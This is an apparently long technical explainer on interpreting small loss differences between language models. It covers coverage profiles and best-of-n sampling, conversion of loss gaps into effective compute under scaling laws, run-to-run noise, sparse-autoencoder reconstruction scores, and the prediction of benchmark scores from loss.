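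Cov_N = P( reference probability / model probability ≥ N )

Lower coverage is better here, but many papers use "coverage" to mean pass@k, where higher is better. The KL divergence from the reference to the model is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. Very different models can have the same average, as shown by two imaginary models that each have a divergence of 5 nats per answer.

Model C makes every reference answer 148 times less likely than the reference does and puts the rest of its probability on nonsense. Given a perfect scorer, a few hundred attempts would almost always produce an answer as good as the reference's. Model D matches the reference exactly on half of all prompts, so it does as well there on the first attempt. On the other half, it makes the reference answers e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely and may need tens of thousands of attempts. At N = 1,000, the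 coverage profile is 0 for model C and 0.5 for model D.

This is why the success of best-of-n depends on the profile. If the model makes a good answer at most N times less likely than the reference does, a moderate multiple of N attempts will probably find an equally good one. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the scorer is perfect and Cov_N is no more than one half, 2N × ln(1/δ) attempts bring the success rate to within Cov_N + δ of the reference's. For N = 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about 920 attempts. Conversely, they prove that for any model and any reference, there is some task on which N attempts fall short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. The task in the proof is a worst case because the only acceptable answers are ones that the model makes much less likely than the reference does. On an ordinary task, other answers may be equally acceptable.

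A low KL divergence guarantees a good coverage profile, though only weakly:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

At 5 nats per answer and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.85, so as much as 85 percent of the reference could be out of reach. Chen and colleagues' proof gives a slightly sharper bound, in which the denominator is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is the formula for the KL of best-of-N, so the share of the reference that N attempts can't reach is at most the model's divergence divided by the KL of best-of-N.

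Turning the bound around and ignoring constant factors gives a rule for the number of attempts that will suffice:

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

Here ε is the shortfall in success rate that we are willing to accept. If a model diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token answer is 5 nats. With ε = 0.5, the rule then gives e^10, or about 22,000 attempts. Keeping the constants raises this to around 60,000, so the estimate is meaningful only to an order of magnitude. The rule is meant to cover cases like model D. For model C, which has the same divergence, it overstates the number of attempts by a factor of about a hundred.

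A model with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token would be closer to the reference than any model in the running example. Suppose the divergence on answers equals the reducible loss. The stronger pair of models is then 25 and 20 nats from the reference over 500 tokens, and the rule gives about 5 × 10^21 attempts for the older model and 2 × 10^17 for the newer. A fall of 0.01 nats per token therefore divides the worst-case number of attempts by 22,000, and the factor is the same for the weaker pair. Models with losses in this range solve many problems of that length within a few attempts, far fewer than the rule gives. The factor also depends heavily on the accepted shortfall ε, and rises to 5 × 10^21 when ε is 0.1.

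### Lower divergence, fewer solved problems

Chen and colleagues tested whether KL or coverage better predicts success, using small transformers that search for paths through graphs. Each graph had eight layers of four points between a start and a finish. Six layers had one point that led onward and two layers had two, so there were four valid routes. The reference always followed one of them. In 90 percent of the graphs, a rule about odd and even numbers determined which of the two points the reference used, and in the other 10 percent the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but this was too hard for the model to work out. The model trained first on an even mixture that included both kinds, then on the 90/10 mixture.

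During this further training, the KL divergence kept falling. The coverage profile improved for a while and then got worse, as the model got better on the common kind of graph and worse on the rarer kind. The two measures predicted success about equally well with few attempts. With many attempts, coverage predicted it better, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to sample from.

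As a simplified example, suppose the model cannot predict which of two routes the reference will take, and the reference takes the first route 90 percent of the time.

| | Model gives each route 50% | Model gives the routes 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with five attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |

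The model with 90 and 10 percent has less than half the divergence of the other and is much better on the first attempt. With five attempts it is slightly worse, because it seldom tries the rarer route. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how many attempts a user can make.

Another experiment used paths with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. By the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the path length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. About 5 percent of the graphs followed a rule that the model could not learn. If the model guesses at every fork in such a graph, each fork adds ln 2 to the divergence, so longer paths have larger divergences. Each of these failures counts only once in the coverage profile, however badly the model fails. A model that gives zero probability to one rare answer has an infinite divergence, even if that is the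 only answer it can't produce. For long answers, the rule N ≈ exp(KL/ε) can therefore greatly overestimate the number of attempts needed.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. The models had only a few layers, and Chen and colleagues designed the mixture so that improving on one kind of graph would make the model worse on the other. A larger model might learn to tell the two kinds apart, which would remove the conflict. Their theory also assumes that the training data contain good answers to the task reasonably often. The coverage profile compares complete texts, but a mathematics problem usually has many derivations that end in the same correct number. Chen and colleagues note that a version of the profile that counts only final answers can be much lower. For such tasks, the ordinary profile exaggerates how many attempts a model needs.

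The conflict between one attempt and many also appears in a more realistic model than the toy graphs. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. All versions began with two passes of ordinary training on cross-entropy loss. Compared with continuing that training, training for success within 64 attempts lowered pass@1 by 2.28 percentage points and raised pass@64 by 7.80. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which pass@N got worse as training continued and loss fell. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems makes a model more confident about a few kinds of answer, while successive general-purpose models may differ by improvements on nearly everything. The graph experiment shows that a lower loss can come with fewer solved problems, but not how often this happens.

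An evaluator with access to both models can measure pass@k on the tasks of interest instead of converting a KL difference into attempts. The success rate has to be measured separately for each problem, because the average alone doesn't predict how much extra attempts will help. A model that solves every problem 1 percent of the time will solve about 63 percent of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others has the same average, but 100 attempts will still solve only 1 percent.

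When success is too rare to measure this way, an evaluator can use a substitute based on the coverage profile. The true profile can't be computed for natural text because nobody knows the reference probabilities, but the evaluator can compare the two models with each other. This means counting how often, on a set of held-out answers, the newer model gives an answer at least N times the probability that the older model gives it. In the running example, the count would show whether the newer model gains about 5 nats on every answer or 100 nats on one answer in twenty. Chen and colleagues use counts of this kind to choose between checkpoints, and in the graph experiment this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL did. The count requires only the two models' probabilities for the held-out answers, which the evaluator would already have from computing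 the loss.

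## How much training compute is a loss difference worth?

Developers lower a model's loss largely by using more training compute. A loss difference can therefore be expressed as how many times more compute the older model would have needed to reach the newer model's loss. If it would have needed four times as much, the improvement is worth a factor of four. Researchers call this measure effective compute. It puts gains from better algorithms, cleaner datasets and larger computer clusters on one scale, and some companies' safety policies define triggers in terms of effective compute.

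### From loss to compute

The conversion starts from the Hoffmann scaling law, in which the reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to train it on about 1 percent less text. The best split is the point where this trade no longer helps:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

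The two terms therefore keep the same ratio along the whole path of best splits, which means that they shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), equal rates require αa = β(1−a), or a = β/(α+β). Each term, and so the whole reducible loss, then falls as:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published Chinchilla values give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Turning the relation around gives the conversion:

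compute multiple = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/0.154)

In the running example, matching the better model's loss takes about 1.4 times as much compute for the weaker pair, from (0.20/0.19)^6.5, and about 4.3 times as much for the stronger pair, from (0.05/0.04)^6.5. Doubling the compute removes a tenth of the reducible loss, which is 0.02 nats for the weaker pair and 0.005 nats for the stronger.

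These multiples assume an optimal split between model size and amount of training text. Close to that split, extra compute helps about equally whether it goes to parameters or text. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla would need 1.46 times the parameters or 1.48 times the tokens to lower its loss by another 0.01 nats. But many developers train smaller models on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. By the same fit, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 2.8 times the text or 1.2 times the parameters to lower its loss by another 0.01 nats. Training it takes 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but a model with the optimal split would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of that. A model's training compute can therefore be a poor guide to its effective compute.

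### The answer depends on the floor

The table shows how much training compute a loss difference of 0.01 nats is worth under four scaling laws. The first has no floor, like the law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

| Scaling law | Floor | Exponent | 2.00 → 1.99 | 1.85 → 1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 1.69 | 0.155 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
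| Running example | 1.80 | 0.154 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.37 | 7.7 |

The three laws with a floor roughly agree for the weaker pair, but their estimates for the stronger pair range from 1.5 to 7.7. Even that range understates the uncertainty. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, and raising it by that amount puts it at 1.85, so no amount of compute would be enough to reach the newer model's loss of 1.84.

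Estimates of how much compute a loss difference is worth become less reliable when a curve is extrapolated far from the runs it was fitted to. Near those runs, different fits have similar slopes, and only the local slope matters for a small step. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted two formulas to the same runs, which used models of up to 1 billion parameters. The Hoffmann formula gave a floor of 1.42 and an implied exponent of 0.133. A newer formula, which lets the benefit of more text depend on the model's size, gave 1.03 and 0.084. Its error was a third as large when predicting the losses of larger models that neither fit had used. At a loss of 2.40 nats, a fall of 0.01 is worth 8 percent more compute by the first fit and 9 percent by the second. At a loss of 1.50, far below anything in the experiment, the same fall would be worth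 2.7 times the compute by the first fit and 1.3 times by the second.

A developer who has recently trained a series of similar models with slightly less compute than the newest one can measure how loss falls with compute near that scale, and so hardly needs to know the loss floor. Without those measurements, an outsider who applies published constants to a frontier model gets an estimate that depends entirely on the floor.

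The floor can even determine which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that differ in where they apply a step called normalization. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each version, the older one seemed to overtake the newer one at scales beyond the experiment. When they used the same floor for both, the newer one stayed ahead.

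Published error bars have sometimes understated this uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range only 0.001 wide for the exponent a, which governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered data from the Chinchilla charts and got a range about 0.045 wide. An algorithm by Mlodozeniec and Frei searches all combinations of the constants within wide limits and returns guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the loss that any near-best fit predicts at a given scale. These bounds cover only uncertainty in the fit, and the formula may still be wrong. Even so, an evaluator who receives a single compute multiple could reasonably ask for a range.

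### Noise between runs

A difference of 0.01 nats may also be partly luck. Training starts from random parameters and takes the text in random order, so two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), a standard model with 191 million parameters reached 2.6234 nats with one random seed and 2.6144 with another. The paper's design had a lower loss than the standard one by 0.0047 and 0.0064 with two seeds, and a higher loss by 0.0011 with a third. At 374 million parameters, its loss was lower by 0.023 and 0.026, well above the 0.009 gap between the smaller standard model's two runs.

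Estimates of the noise vary with the setup. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, and up to three times that under less favourable training settings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.002 for its better runs on one collection of web text and 0.01 on another. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model with very little training text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text varied by 0.0002 to 0.003, depending on the settings.

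The difference in loss between two independent runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single run. If the standard deviation of a single run is 0.0027, that of the difference is about 0.004, so a fall of 0.01 is probably real, but if it is 0.008, the same fall could easily be chance. An error of up to 0.004 in either direction could move the weaker pair's compute multiple from 1.4 to between 1.2 and 1.6, and the stronger pair's from 4.3 to between 2.3 and 8.5.

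Measuring loss on a limited sample of test text adds a smaller error. Ajroldi and colleagues put it at 0.0006 nats with 840 million test tokens, and Porian and colleagues at 0.001 to 0.002 nats with 160 million. Much of this error cancels when both models are scored on the same text, because they tend to have high loss on the same passages.

Repeated runs would settle many doubtful cases, but *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that they are uncommon at the scale of billions of parameters. With three seeds per method, that paper could rule out a benefit of more than 0.0025 nats from one technique at 3.1 billion parameters. For the largest models, an outsider has to guess how large the noise is, though it seems to shrink as models improve. A standard deviation can also miss the occasional run that goes badly wrong. In *PolyPythias*,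 Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found training generally very consistent, with a few outliers.

### Tuning and schedules

Errors in the baseline can be much larger than this noise, and repeating a run does not remove them. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). Porian and colleagues found that either tuning these settings or shortening the warmup (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats per token, fifty times the difference in the running example. Neither change had much effect on their larger models.

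If small models are badly tuned and large ones are not, loss appears to fall faster with compute than it really does, so a given improvement in loss seems worth less compute than it is.

Lourie and colleagues measured in 2026 how much tuning it takes to avoid the problem. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of random settings at each size and keeping the best. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 settings. One appeared with 64 but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The search is still practical because their smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

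The learning-rate schedule can bias the slope in the opposite direction. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops noticeably as they do. Porian and colleagues found that this helps more as compute grows, so a series of models trained without it understates how much extra compute reduces the loss. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the drop depends on model size, the amount of text, the learning rate and the batch size, contrary to an earlier paper's proposal that it is constant. An evaluator who receives a checkpoint from the middle of training therefore can't subtract a fixed amount from its loss to predict the final loss.

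Changes in the training data are even harder to handle. Adding text that resembles the test set lowers the measured loss, so the conversion gives a higher figure for effective compute even if the model has learned nothing else useful.

### GPT-4 at a tenth of its compute

Converting a loss difference into training compute is most useful when another way of reporting the difference makes it look negligible. The clearest example is in interpretability, the attempt to understand how models work internally.

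Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximates these activations by combining a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to a recognisable concept. To check how much the approximation leaves out, they run the language model with the approximated activations in place of the real ones and measure how much its loss rises.

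Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million entries, at a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. The usual score at the time was "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines as:

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H0 is its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. For GPT-4, the score was 98.2 percent, but the loss with the reconstructions was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

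Both figures describe the same rise in loss. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss, but the weaker model of the running example can stand in for it. Cutting that model's compute to a tenth raises its reducible loss by 0.085 nats, from 0.20 to 0.285. If that is just 1.8 percent of the increase caused by zeroing, then zeroing must raise the loss by about 4.7 nats. A model with that much added loss can barely predict text, so almost any other model looks good by comparison. Even a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, whose loss would be 0.38 nats above normal, would "recover" 92 percent.

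The score therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline. Against a milder baseline that raised the loss by 0.5 nats, the same reconstructions would score 83 percent. Autoencoders on the same layer of the same model share one baseline, so the choice doesn't affect how they rank. But it can seriously mislead anyone who reads 98 percent as a measure of how much of the model the reconstructions preserve.

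Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure for this reason, though it has drawbacks. Calculating it requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, which OpenAI had and most outsiders do not. They used only 64-token passages, so the figure doesn't cover what GPT-4 does with longer documents. And a damaged GPT-4 may differ in its abilities from an undamaged smaller model with the same loss.

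A later experiment showed that removing a loss difference worth a great deal of compute may take very little compute. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the autoencoder unchanged and made small adjustments to the language model around it. On Google's open Gemma models, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in loss. The adjustment used 15 million tokens, while the models had originally trained on trillions. In the stand-in example, closing half the gap would raise the equivalent compute from 10 percent to about 29 percent. That gain is equivalent to about a fifth of the original training run, though the adjustment used only a tiny fraction of that compute. Effective compute measures how much pretraining would produce the same improvement, and other methods can require far less compute.

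### Are the returns diminishing?

When the scaling exponent is small, lowering the loss takes much more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, observes that large multiples of compute can produce only modest reductions in loss. With the exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Each further reduction of 0.01 nats also takes a larger multiple than the last. Going from 0.05 to 0.04 takes 4.3 times the compute, from 0.04 to 0.03 takes 6.5 times, from 0.03 to 0.02 takes 14 times, and from 0.02 to 0.01 takes 91 times. Together, these four steps multiply the compute by about 36,000.

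The philosopher Toby Ord stresses how much compute it takes to lower the loss, and calls this the "scaling paradox". On this view, a developer who reports a lower loss after using ten times as much compute has mostly shown how little the extra compute helped.

According to the writer Gwern Branwen's "scaling hypothesis", the last fractions of a bit of improvement in loss come from learning the hardest skills. A model can learn spelling, common phrases and grammar early because they help with nearly every sentence. The remaining loss comes partly from tokens that the model can predict only by following an argument or doing a calculation. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right result rises from 0.1 to 0.99. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0023 nats.

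The two positions are arithmetically compatible, because one concerns how much compute it takes to lower the loss by a nat and the other concerns how much ability that adds. They disagree about how ability depends on loss. If ability rises by the same amount each time the reducible loss halves, then every 90-fold increase in compute brings an equal gain. A company that tripled its compute each year would halve its reducible loss about every four years and make steady progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to the nats removed, each halving brings half the gain of the one before, and the enormous amount of compute needed for later halvings is a good reason to expect a slowdown.

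The compute needed to lower the loss is better established than the effect on what a model can do, at least within the range where people have trained models. Small improvements in loss may still be important, because people use language models for their abilities. The argument that these improvements reflect hard skills is incomplete, since the remaining loss also includes obscure surnames, the dates of minor events and authors' habits of punctuation, and a model can lower its loss by memorising more of them. A fall of 0.01 nats might come mostly from better reasoning or mostly from trivia, and the average loss doesn't distinguish them. The hypothesis is a good reason not to dismiss a small fall in loss, but it doesn't establish that any particular fall matters.

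### What a multiple of compute enables

Converting the fall in loss into compute doesn't remove this ambiguity. The factor of 4.3 between the stronger pair is an estimate of how much more compute the improvement would have taken, under one scaling law and with one method of training. We would need separate evidence to know whether a factor of 4.3 separates a model that can't help with a dangerous task from one that can. Porian and colleagues name this as a limitation of the whole approach, which deals with pretraining loss "rather than more direct measures of a model's capabilities". The conversion also leaves out what post-training adds, although researchers sometimes express that as a multiple of compute too.

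A compute multiple is easier to interpret when models exist at both ends of it. If a developer has trained two models on the same data, one with four times the compute of the other, evaluators can test both and see what a factor of four changed. They can then expect a new algorithm worth a factor of four to bring a similar change at that scale. Similarly, the figure of 10 percent for GPT-4 becomes informative when somebody compares GPT-4 with a real model trained on a tenth of its compute. If a new model has the lowest loss anyone has reached, there is no earlier model with that much effective compute to compare it with, so evaluators have to test the new model to find out what it can do.

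## How well does loss predict scores on tasks?

Developers want to know how a model will score on tests before they pay to train it. Evaluators also want to know whether a 0.01-nat drop in a new model's loss is likely to make a detectable difference on any test. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but test scores often change irregularly, so the usual approach is to predict the loss first and then convert it into a score.

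### Two steps from a training plan to a score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to predict scores on multiple-choice tests from loss. A question in one of these tests, HellaSwag, describes an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog, and offers four continuations. The researchers compute the model's loss on each continuation, in bits per byte, and count the one with the lowest loss as its answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter.

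The first step predicts the "task loss", which is the model's loss on the correct answers. Bhagia and colleagues used the Hoffmann formula for this, with separate constants for each test. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For HellaSwag, the fitted curve was:

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74 × (L − 0.77)))

Accuracy is about 26 percent when the task loss L is high, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and approaches 99 percent as L falls. Accuracy changes fastest at L = 0.77.

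To find the constants, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. They trained four models at each of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the scores of two much larger models from the institute's OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute for the two large models.

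| Test | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
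| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The predictions for the first four tests were within about 2 points. For the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. On ARC-Challenge, both steps contributed to a 10-point error. The first step predicted a task loss 7 percent too high for the 7B model. Given the true loss, the curve would have predicted a score of about 57 percent, so a little over half of the error came from the first step. The rest came from the curve. The small models had never reached its steep part, so the researchers had to infer the slope from the flatter part.

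The method predicted the difference between two successive models' scores, which is what someone comparing them needs, better than it predicted the scores themselves. On average, the 13B model beat the 7B model by 1.6 points, and the predicted gain was 1.5. On individual tests, the predicted gain was off by an average of 0.8 points, while the predicted scores were off by about 4. The error in the gain was smaller because a curve that is too low for one model is usually too low for the other. Still, 0.8 points is half the average gain, and on OpenBookQA the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

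Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on C4, a general collection of web pages. For the 7B model, predictions missed the true score by an average of 3.0 percent of that score with the C4 loss and 5.9 percent with the task loss. For the 13B model, the errors were 5.4 and 6.1 percent. Loss on general text can therefore predict scores reasonably well within one family of models trained on the same mixture of data. They kept the task loss because it worked better on MMLU, the test they cared about most.

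### The same fall in loss on the flat and steep parts

The running example's fall of 0.01 nats per token is 0.0036 bits per byte at four bytes per token. Suppose that the task loss on HellaSwag falls by the same amount. The fitted curve then gives these gains:

| Task loss before (bits per byte) | Accuracy before | Gain in accuracy | Extra correct answers out of 10,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 27.1% | 0.05 points | 5 |
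| 0.90 | 37.7% | 0.45 points | 45 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 0.84 points | 84 |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 0.31 points | 31 |

The gain at 0.77 is about 17 times the gain at 1.10. Accuracy changes only when the correct continuation becomes more probable than the best wrong one. A weak model that gets better at English assigns more probability to all four continuations, so few answers change. A strong model already gets most questions right. For a model between the two, many questions are nearly tied, and a small improvement is enough to get them right.

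HellaSwag has an unusually steep curve. On MMLU, the same fall in loss would add about 0.3 points at the steepest point of the curve. These gains would look modest in a table of results, but other tests may have steeper curves. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss falls to a certain level.

### From one loss to another

The table assumes that the task loss falls as much as the average loss, which need not be true. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how one loss changes with another. They trained 528 models on six datasets, ranging from educational web pages to pure computer code, and found that a simple formula connects a model's training loss to its loss on other text:

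other loss = K × (training loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ is the floor for the training text. E₁ is the loss on the other text that would remain after unlimited training on the original dataset. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, equal falls in training loss bring equal falls in the other loss. As training loss drops, those falls in the other loss get larger if κ is below 1 and smaller if κ is above 1.

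On the multiple-choice tests, κ was usually below 1. If κ is 0.7, for example, a fall in reducible loss from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the task loss about 1.6 times as much as a fall from 0.20 to 0.19. This gives some support to the idea that the last improvements in loss matter more than the early ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the test material may resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late. For models trained mostly on English and scored on code, κ was above 1, so better prediction of English helped less and less. E₁ was also well above the loss that training on code would reach. A very low loss on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that a model is skilled in a subject its training data barely cover.

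The formula extrapolated well to models with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. In a harder experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained only eight small models on a new dataset and used a large model trained on a different dataset to predict how a large model trained on the new data would do. The average error was 1.6 percent for the loss on HellaSwag and 10.2 percent for ARC-Easy. Assuming that the two large models had the same loss gave errors of 9.2 and 24.8 percent. But 1.6 percent of a loss near 3 nats is about 0.05 nats, five times the difference in the running example. The method helps to choose between datasets but is too coarse to predict the effect of a 0.01-nat change.

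### Training data fix the relation

If the constants were the same for every model, an evaluator would need to measure them only once. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for what changes them. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, varied one factor at a time, and checked whether the new models still fell on the same curve.

Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, and changing the tokenizer shifted it moderately. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that processes text in a very different way, made little difference. Changing the model size, the length of text the model could read at once, or the learning rate made no noticeable difference. Models trained on a collection called The Pile fell on the same curve as models trained on a version with the duplicates removed, so the effect of the training data seems to depend on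 the kind of text it contains.

Lourie and colleagues both relied on this result and checked it in their 2026 work on small models. Their two versions of the transformer, trained on the same data, followed a common trend when they plotted accuracy on several easy tests against loss. They say the correspondence also holds across tokenizers, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found different curves even for two nearly identical tokenizers, which differed in how they marked the beginning and end of a text.

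Both findings are about fairly small models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. Some of their models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge even though their losses followed the curve closely, so losses can be smoothly related without visible progress on a test.

A given difference in loss between models from different developers doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in task scores. The developers use different training data, so the relation between loss and score differs between their models, and the model with the higher loss may score better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give examples from models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, another large collection. The two groups had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag accuracy when loss was measured on C4. But when it was measured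 on programs in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 scored much better on HellaSwag even at a higher loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which helps a model predict programs but does little to help it predict the everyday scenes in HellaSwag.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the text used to measure loss changed which training data looked better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, RedPajama looked like better training data than C4. When they measured it on programs, C4 looked better, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

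Bits per byte doesn't remove this problem, because it corrects for the length of tokens but not for differences in training data. An evaluator comparing models from two developers, or successive models from one developer whose data changed, should run the tests on both models. If the data stayed the same, the evaluator can plot the scores of older models against their loss and use the curve to estimate how much a further fall in loss should improve scores.

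### Eighteen tests out of 46

Even with the data held fixed, scores on many tests don't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had found that average scores over many tests were predictable. Individually, only 18 of the tests (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose quickly.

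This result is easy to overstate. Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A test that stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve fails that criterion, although the two-step method could predict its scores if some of the small models had reached the steep part. Other failures depended on the experiment. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, but not in a second set of models whose losses were all similar. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's study but improved cleanly in the other, which offered the models a different number of answer choices.

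The model ladder has the opposite bias. Bhagia and colleagues began with ten tests and dropped two, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not improve steadily in the small models. (Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.) The prediction errors they report are therefore for tests that had already shown some regularity. Scores on a new test of a dangerous skill might or might not improve steadily, and the only way to find out is to run the test on a series of models.

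### Two results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a lower loss brings better scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on limited amounts of text. Some models saw each document once, others saw it many times, and a third group also trained on paraphrases that another language model had written, such as a document rewritten as a table or a list of questions. When the researchers plotted test results against loss on held-out text, in bits per byte, all the runs fell on a single curve. This was true of average accuracy over five tests and of the loss on correct answers to harder tests, including mathematics and programming problems.

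Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings, then used the models to predict 36 properties, such as whether a molecule acts against HIV. Loss fell steadily with larger models, more data and longer training. Larger models also usually predicted the properties better. More data improved predictions up to about 2.7 billion tokens, then brought little or no further gain. With longer training, scores peaked before the model had gone through its data once. When the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple predictor on top, lower loss tended to go with a worse score for 26 of the 36 properties.

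In Qin and colleagues' tests, the answer is a piece of text, so a model that predicts text well can already do much of what the tests require. The chemical models instead had to supply information to a new predictor that learned from labelled examples. Guessing a missing atom from its neighbours doesn't necessarily help with that. Sagawa and Kojima ruled out one simpler explanation, that the test molecules were too unlike the training ones, because the loss on the test molecules kept falling as well.

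Their training runs were also extreme. The model in the long-training experiment had under 5 million parameters and processed about 35,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A model trained for that long may lower its loss by learning details of notation that are useless for anything else. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, used a single collection of text and paraphrases of documents from it. If the kind of training data determines the relation between loss and accuracy, their results should fall on a single curve, as they did. They also averaged accuracy over several tests, which can hide a drop in accuracy on one of them.

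Loss therefore predicts scores best when the models share their training data, the test itself consists of predicting text, and the small models already make visible progress on it. It predicts the average score over many tests better than the score on any single test. Lourie and colleagues argue that a researcher who only wants a better model can rely on loss if the data are fixed, because the better design reaches a given loss, and whatever abilities come with it, with less compute. An evaluator has a harder task, because they need to know what the newer model does better and by how much.

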